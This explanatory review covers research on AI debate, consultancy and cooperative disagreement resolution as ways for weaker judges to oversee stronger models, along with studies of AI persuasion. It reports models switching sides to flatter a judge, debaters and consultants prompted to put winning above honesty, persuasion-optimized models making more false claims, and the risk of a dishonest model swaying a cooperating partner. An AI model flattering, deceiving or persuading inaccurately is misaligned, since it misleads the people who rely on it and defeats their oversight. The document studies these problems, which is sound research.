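Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. They told one model that ranked duty above retribution, for instance, that the judge was vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without the description. Expecting an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. GPT-4o and o3 switched more often before debates than before consultancies, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite. Switching sides to please the judge is flattery in Socrates's sense, and it weakens the reply that debaters in the original design are free to defend what they believe.

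The judge that actually decided these debates had no assigned outlook and was told to be objective. All four models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their own beliefs, in both debate and consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief on the same question. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It preferred the arguments against the debater's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The researchers suggest that defending a claim one rejects takes more effort and so produces a more elaborate argument, as seems to happen with human liars, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to machines.

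The arguments that rated better lost more often, the reverse of what Habermas's phrase describes, but this may only reflect different standards, since one model compared single arguments and another judged whole debates. The judge's prior beliefs may also explain the persuasion result. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge settled on the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Language models trained on similar text may well share opinions. If they do, a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's belief too, and could have won without arguing any better.

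### Letting the two systems agree

If the contest is the trouble, an obvious remedy is to let the two systems cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented a way of doing this at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. It borrows from human mediation, and in particular from a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for the specific point that their disagreement rests on. The protocol runs as follows:

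1. Two expert models answer a question separately and give their reasoning. If the answers differ, the exchange begins.
2. Each expert reads the other's reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, it says whose argument is stronger: its own, the other's or neither.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
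5. The experts repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree, or until they have taken five turns.
6. A weaker judge reads the final answers and reasoning and decides. It may reject an answer that both experts accept.

In one example, the player must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and say which of five values turns up along the way. GPT-4o answered 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7. Each expert then accepted the other's argument, so they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn GPT-4o accepted the solution (3 + 3/7) × 7, and Claude stuck with it, noting that the rival solution, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves one of the 7s unused. Someone who couldn't solve the puzzle could still check this by counting the numbers in each solution. In a debate about the same puzzle, Claude raised the same objection and GPT-4o defended 6 to the end, but the judge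 still got the answer right.

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one expert was right and the other wrong. They used two pairs of experts and two weak models as judges, again with no people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and both judges.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
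|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after two separate cases, with no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did about as well as a coin toss between the experts' two answers. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but most of the average gain came from the second pair of experts. With the first pair, the judges did best when they read two separate cases from experts who never spoke to each other. A supervisor who ignored the arguments and always believed the stronger expert would have beaten every protocol overall.

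That last comparison favors the stronger expert, because it happened to be right on more of the chosen questions. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the hardest set, however, GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time. One of the two had started with the right answer, but they usually settled on the wrong one.

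Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and their theory shows how much it matters. Let *T* be the chance that the experts agree on the true answer, *A* the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and *D* the chance that they still disagree at the end, so that *T* + *A* + *D* = 1. Suppose the judge accepts whatever the experts agree on and, when they disagree, picks the right answer with probability *q*. The judge is then right with probability *T* + *qD*. Debaters never agree, so in a debate *D* is 1 and the judge is right with probability *q*. If *q* is the same in both protocols, a little algebra shows that cooperation does better when

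*T* / (*T* + *A*) > *q*

When the experts agree, they must be right more often than the judge would be when choosing between them. A very weak judge's accuracy, *q*, is close to one half, so the experts need only be right in most of the cases where they agree. With a better judge, they must be right more often. This fits a further test with GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, in which disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with stronger ones.

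The experts were usually confident in the wrong answers they kept or adopted, much as they were in the right ones, so they gave little warning of the traps.

### The Habermas Machine

By Habermas's standards, disagreement resolution is a better conversation than debate, because the participants can concede a point, try to convince each other, and aim at agreement. But only the machines take part, and the judge is even further from the discussion than a debate judge, who at least hears a case against the answer she accepts.

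Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described another cooperative system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts statements that it predicts the whole group will endorse, the members criticise the favoured draft, and the model revises it in response. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those that human mediators wrote, and they often moved towards a shared position after deliberating.

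The people in these groups are roughly equals, and the machine has no answer of its own to defend. They are also good judges of its work. Each member knows her own opinion better than the model does, so she can tell at once if a draft misrepresents her. On a political question, the members' willingness to endorse a statement is a large part of what makes it good. None of this holds for a supervisor who wants to know whether a superior reasoner's answer in physics is correct. A group could unanimously endorse a statement containing a factual error, and nobody in the process is responsible for finding it.

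Jiang and colleagues describe their work as inverting this use of AI, since they apply methods of human mediation to supervising machines. The success of the Habermas Machine is weak evidence for their approach, because mediation deals with differences that the people involved understand, while scalable oversight has to deal with errors that the human supervisor cannot see.

### What cooperation gives up

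A defender of debate will ask why a cooperative expert would expose the other expert's errors. A debater does so to win, whereas an expert in disagreement resolution does so only because it is instructed to. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both protocols to a similar degree.

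The defender has good reason to reject that last claim. A lone liar in a debate faces an opponent that gains by catching it, whereas in the cooperative protocol it faces a colleague that is looking for reasons to agree. If the liar wins that colleague over, the judge never hears an objection. Training could make this worse, since rewarding the experts for agreeing would teach them to agree whether or not the answer was true.

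The experiment provides little evidence about these incentives because it compared two conversation formats without training the models for either. The debaters argued to win, and the cooperative experts sought the truth, only because prompts told them to. In one side test, the researchers told an expert to flatter the other and hurry it towards agreement, and the number of correct answers out of 126 changed by at most one. An instruction like that may have little effect on current models, but a habit of pleasing others acquired over long training could be harder to overcome.

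Opposing lawyers in court often cooperate by agreeing on the facts that neither expects to gain from disputing, and they argue only over the rest. AI debaters could do the same, which would narrow the dispute for the judge and still leave each debater a reason to attack whatever remained.

When debaters cooperate fully, only the judge is left to catch a false agreement. In the experiment, the judge model GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it received.

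## Whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth

Keeping the debaters opposed is worthwhile only if debate helps the judge and keeps helping as the debaters become more persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using both people and language models as judges. The hope that debate lets the better argument prevail depends more on this experiment than on any other.

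### A story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test built on long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which are typically about 7,000 tokens, or some 5,000 words. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to know them. The researchers kept only questions that all earlier readers with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of readers given only 45 seconds with the story had got right. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated the best decoy.

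Both debaters read the story and the judge did not, which is the information gap described earlier. Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's argument until the next round. They were prompted to open with some background, then attack the opponent's argument, then defend their own against the opponent's attack. Each argument could be up to 150 words. A consultant argued alone and could write up to 300 words per round, so judges read at most 900 words in either format.

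Software checked every quotation against the story. If the words matched exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the judge saw the quotation highlighted in green. Other quotations appeared in yellow, and the judge was told not to trust them.

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 drafts of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, standing in for the judge and without access to the story, estimated how likely each draft was to win, and the debater used the top-rated one. The opponent's argument for that round did not exist yet, so a placeholder line took its place. The researchers did not retrain the debaters or tell the rater which answer was right.

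The prompts for consultants, and for debaters whose judge could ask questions, included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", which in Habermas's terms is an instruction to act strategically.

### How well the judges did

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a referral-based hiring platform and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped anyone who often disagreed with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, which left 21.

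The main test used 47 new questions and produced 953 verdicts. In some debates and consultancies, the judges only read a finished transcript, while in others they could ask questions after each round. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

The unaided human score comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline. The comparison between consultancy and debate is firmer, because the same people judged both on the same questions. Debate cut their error rate from 22% to 12%.

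Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read. This would make sense if the opposing debater already asks the important questions. The judges' confidence was also informative about their accuracy. Keeping only the verdicts on finished debates that judges gave with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

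The researchers also read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In one case, the question was why nobody in a small town knew a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant argued that he was using a false name. It quoted several locals who had never heard of him and left out a line about centuries of travel from a home near Canopus. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor using an alias, but could not ask for that line because the judge didn't know it existed.

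Wrong verdicts in debates had a different cause. In 67% of them, the honest debater chose its evidence badly. In one story, two aliens meet in Tangier and explain why they are on Earth. Paul is researching humans as a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The lying debater attributed the narrator's words to Paul. The quotation was genuine, so it appeared in green. The honest debater correctly replied that the narrator had said this, but it repeated its first quotation instead of quoting the surrounding lines, which make clear who is speaking. The judge picked the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the green highlighting made the liar seem trustworthy.

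### Measuring persuasiveness

Persuasiveness here means how often a judge chooses a debater's side, so it can be measured without an answer key. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They made the debaters from four language models by varying the number of drafts and, in some cases, having the debater revise its argument after criticism. When two debaters met, they argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither benefited from getting the easier side.

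The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so the stronger debater should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of the time. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and the stronger debater should win about 76% of the time.

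The researchers did have an answer key, so they could also give each debater separate ratings for defending true answers and false ones. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the truth, then in debates against a copy of itself, the true side should win about 64% of the time, meaning the judge is right that often.

Now suppose better drafts add 50 points to both ratings. The debater is more persuasive, but the lead is still 100 points, so the judge is no more accurate. If the drafts instead add 150 points on the true side and 50 on the false side, the lead grows to 200 points and accuracy rises to about 76%. On this scale, the human judges' 88% accuracy corresponds to a lead of roughly 350 points.

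In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. The more persuasive the debater was, the more often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, chose the right answer. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate judges, but their accuracy also rose with the debater's persuasiveness. Skill helped debaters defend true answers more than false ones, as the case for debate requires.

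### Why consultancy went the other way

As consultants became more persuasive, the model judge's accuracy fell. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the chance that a consultant persuades the judge when it defends the right answer, and *b* the chance that it does so when it defends the wrong one. Each case arises half the time, so the judge is right with probability

½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

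Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. If the consultant argues for each equally often, it succeeds 60% of the time on average, and the judge is right 70% of the time. If better drafts raise those two rates to 90% and 80%, the consultant succeeds 85% of the time, but the judge's accuracy drops to 55%. In a debate, the two sides cannot both become more successful, because one side wins only when the other loses.

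The argument for debate implied only that greater persuasiveness would not help judges in consultancy. It actually made judges less accurate, because consultants' persuasiveness increased more when they argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so choosing among many drafts improves arguments for wrong answers more and can find deceptive approaches that the model would not usually take.

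The same search could help both the lying debater and its honest opponent. With 16 drafts to choose from, the honest debater was more likely to find the passage that settled the question, and the researchers had picked questions with clear answers in the story. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. The human trial also fits this explanation, since most of the mistakes after debates happened because the honest debater chose evidence poorly, which a better debater would have avoided.

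The trend also depended on which model chose the drafts. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, rated them, the link between persuasiveness and the GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy was weaker. So part of the benefit may come from tailoring evidence to what convinces a particular judge.

### The trend has not been shown with people

Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate and fell with it in consultancy, but they measured these trends only with language models as judges. In their main human trial, people judged more accurately after debates than after consultancies. That trial used debaters at only one level of persuasiveness, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, so it did not measure how people's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive.

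A smaller experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers showed human judges debates and consultancies by two weaker models and collected 519 verdicts on 32 questions. Persuasiveness ratings, based on model judges' verdicts, were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, 79 for Claude 2.1 with four drafts, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts. Human judges were less accurate after debates between either of the weaker models than after debates between GPT-4 models, which fits the hopeful view that more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth.

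But the two weaker models produced very similar results, although 139 points separated them, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers concluded that people and models probably differ in what persuades them. The results are suggestive but don't establish a trend, because the experiment had only three debaters, the questions differed, and the scale may not apply to people.

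The preliminary rounds with GPT-4 debaters don't settle the question either. Human accuracy after finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the debaters in the first round didn't select among drafts. The questions, prompts and word limits changed from round to round, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

The human judges also saw arguments that a machine had selected for their effect on a machine rather than on people. A debater that adapted to human judges might find better ways of showing them the truth, or it might find weaknesses that GPT-4-Turbo does not share. This experiment cannot show which would happen.

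### What the set-up supplied

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. They tested how much the quotations mattered, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Compared with debates that included both quotations and arguments, the judge was less accurate when debaters could only argue and much more accurate when they could only quote.

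This is awkward for a method meant to let the better argument prevail, because the debaters' own words, on balance, helped the wrong side. Debaters still argue when they choose which passages to show, and the judge needed somebody to choose them. But the explanations that came with the evidence gave the liar a chance to mislead the judge, as in the debate about Tangier. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a debate easier to read and closer to how people would use such systems. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

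The experiment also tested a gap in information, not in reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo was judging copies of itself and lacked only the story. The human judges could understand the plots and characters once they saw the right passage. In the medical example, both are like a patient who is a doctor but has not seen her own scan. Once somebody shows it to her, she can follow the discussion. Most patients, however, could look at the scan and still not know who was right.

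Khan and colleagues first tried using debaters that were more capable than the judge, before settling on stories that the judge couldn't see. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models on exam questions from many subjects, and did no better than when it answered without the debate. The team suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. The result may not apply to human judges, since Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people judge a more capable model even when no text was hidden from them.

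Screening the judges probably raised the human scores. The researchers selected recruits by how much they agreed with one another rather than by accuracy, because in real supervision nobody would have the answers. The two rankings turned out to be almost the same, however, so the screening removed many of the least accurate people. This does not explain the difference between debate and consultancy, since the remaining 21 people judged both, but a less careful group might benefit less from hearing an opponent. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence.

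The models date from 2023, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. The rising trend covers a narrow range of skill, roughly from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, so it gives little reason to expect that accuracy will keep rising with far stronger debaters. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because this happened less there, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are inclined to deceive.

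### One AI speaking unopposed

Research on political persuasion shows what can happen when a persuasive AI has neither an opponent nor a quotation checker. In the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked to 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political positions. Each model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

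Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model that could search the web to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In a sample, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

The methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When instructed to supply facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

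One of their methods closely resembles the selection of drafts in the debate experiment. A second model read at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one it expected to be most persuasive. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss was small, but in the debate experiment the judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive.

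The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, people responded to the amount of information, and models pushed to produce more of it got more of it wrong.

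Training for persuasion can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. The reward did not distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones. Adding guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account made the models both better behaved and more persuasive, so the two goals do not have to conflict.

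These effects may be smaller outside surveys. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot tried to influence participants' views on universal basic income during ordinary use. Even after the researchers changed the platform to create more openings, the subject never came up with 40% of participants. A debate judge is in a different position because her job is to read the arguments.

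### What an opponent adds

The political study cannot show on its own that an opponent turns persuasion towards the truth, because none of its participants heard an opponent. The two bodies of work also measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a model's claims were true, whereas Khan and colleagues checked whether the judge reached the right answer. A speaker can make true claims and still lead people to a wrong conclusion, or the reverse. Many of the political questions also have no correct answer.

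Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which shows that the trouble with a lone persuader is not confined to politics. Participants answered two-choice questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They discussed some of the questions with a single AI adviser, then answered again. The researchers found little sign that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. When participants received no feedback, an adviser that had been consistently wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been consistently right.

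The best evidence for the opponent's value comes from the consultancies in the debate experiment. The consultants had read the same stories as the debaters, used the same quotation checker and chosen from as many drafts, and the judge read the same number of words. Judges still became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Without an opponent, checked quotations and a word limit were therefore not enough to ensure that greater persuasiveness led judges to the truth, at least when the judges were models. The word limit may also matter in debates, since an opponent with 150 words could not answer 25 claims.

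It is uncertain whether the opponent helps by exposing errors or just by presenting the other case. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, model judges were most accurate after only one or two. In a one-round debate, neither debater has read the other's argument, so each can attack the rival answer but not the particular case for it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, two separate cases helped model judges more than debate did, which also suggests that the opponent helps just by presenting the other case.

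If debate helps mainly because the judge also sees a case for the other answer, she is comparing two collections of evidence, and nobody needs to question the superior reasoner on her behalf. An experiment could test this by showing some judges two consultants who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other, then comparing those judges' verdicts with the verdicts of judges who read a full debate. The human trial did not include that comparison.

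## When debate helps human judges and when it does not

In an earlier experiment, judges read two opposing arguments by writers who had not seen each other's work, and the arguments did not help them choose the right answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about the QuALITY stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned ten cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and fifty cents when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

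The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. They were given the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for a good decoy. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. They also did best with quotations and no arguments across all the questions. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, often after being misled.

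Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs replies to help judges. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they paid writers to rebut the existing arguments, using further quotations. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a pilot group, now had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after reading arguments and rebuttals, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they had only the story and quotations. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and it nearly disappeared when the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

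Two readers who checked a sample of the arguments gave them an average rating above 7 out of 10, so poor writing doesn't explain the result. A likelier reason is that the judges already had most of what a debater could give them, since they could search the story and had the passages that each side thought most important. These experiments therefore test whether argument helps judges who already have evidence, not whether debaters can help somebody who has none. They also don't compare debate with consultancy.

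### Skilled human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or ended the debate.

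The researchers ranked judges by their average score on the formula

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she asked to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, but if she is 90% sure of the wrong answer she scores about −3.4. The formula rewards honest uncertainty and makes long debates slightly costly.

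Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% and ending the session immediately.

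When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, having an opponent made little difference to judges' accuracy, which was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 performed poorly in both roles. In debates, about 35% of the text it quoted repeated quotations it had already shown, compared with 3% for the human debaters. As a consultant defending the wrong answer, it was less convincing than a human. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% of the time when the consultant was human.

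Judges were more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, when skilled people took the place of GPT-4, as the case for debate predicts. The evidence for this trend is thin, because neither GPT-4 figure differs reliably from either human figure. The trend does fit the later human trial by Khan and colleagues, in which a better model that selected among drafts gave debate an advantage much like the one it had with student debaters.

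Michael and colleagues also studied why judges went wrong in about two dozen debates and as many consultancies. Some mistakes had several causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to draw key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, which a better debater might have used. But in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. These last two causes lower *j*, the chance defined earlier that the judge accepts a sound rebuttal. A better honest debater can't prevent such mistakes unless it also makes the rebuttal harder to miss.

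The experiment had some limitations. Six of the participants were on the research team, and the consultancies began months after the debates did. The judges also had no prior opinion about the stories, which is rarely the case when people argue about a question.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, selecting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A general outlook doesn't settle such claims, so someone who firmly believes in masks may still misjudge whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions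 in each of three rounds.

| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy and seems to have raised the sceptics'. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued against a right answer the judge already held, mainstream judges kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. The experiment doesn't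 show why, though people who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust a single AI adviser.

Judges also gave more accurate probabilities after debates than after consultancies, though even after debates they did only slightly better than if they had always said 50%. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

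### Debating unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing debate in the situation it is meant for. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than those in the earlier experiments, and the researchers hid no text from the judges. They recruited laypeople and chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few laypeople would know well, such as pictures of black holes, bioprinted organs and supersonic aircraft. After exclusions, the five experiments with human judges had 507 participants, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy.

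Participants began with a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In the aircraft example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and that the government had paid for exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. After a debate with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn, participants chose again.

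In one debate on this question, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent, writing at the same time, argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A participant who remembers Concorde immediately sees that this argument, though logical, rests on a false premise. One who doesn't has to choose between two confident assertions, with no quotation checker and instructions not to look anything up.

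Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 participants) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Nineteen participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% is worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to be plausible and to fit a mistaken general belief, and arranged for about half the participants to hold that belief. Those participants were right 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it. Participants with the correct general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

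A low starting score also inflates the gain. If people in such a group switch answers at random, more of them will switch to the right answer than away from it, because more of them started out wrong. But random switching by 23 people would have produced a net gain of about four right answers here, and the actual gain was 15. The final score of 53 out of 92 is less impressive, because tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

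Two other groups in the same study read debates in the same way before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Neither rise was statistically reliable on its own. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but it starts from a more ordinary level, and the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

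The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. Different people judged the two formats, and a larger share of the consultancy group held the correct general belief. Final accuracy differed by nine points, which could be due to chance with samples of 92 and 80. The stronger evidence is that many more people changed their minds for the better than for the worse after debates, but not after consultancies.

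#### Related questions and confidence

Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. They gave another 89 people a debate on one question and then asked them a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about the original question, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the new one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result is also compatible with no benefit, because 58.4% was not reliably above chance and the two questions differed. Even a solid result would not show what people had learned. Someone who learned that Concorde carried passengers could answer both questions about supersonic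 flight without getting any better at weighing arguments.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate group. After debates, more confident people were more often right. Among those who judged a debate alone or had not yet discussed it with others, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those at least 75% confident. A supervisor could accept only verdicts that meet this threshold, but that would mean discarding many verdicts. About one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong, compared with about one in 17 at the same threshold in Khan and colleagues' trial.

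### Votes and discussions

Irving and colleagues had suggested polling several judges. The arithmetic favours this only when the judges are better than chance. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This is about 65% for *p* = 0.6 and about 35% for *p* = 0.4, so a vote magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have.

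Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, after the fact, from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident votes were given more weight, the figure rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest in the human study. Accuracy still depended heavily on what the members believed at the start. After the debate, the simple majority was right 83.3% of the time where most members began with the correct general belief, but only 41.7% of the time where most began with the mistaken one. A jury whose members mostly shared the mistaken belief would therefore have been wrong more often than not.

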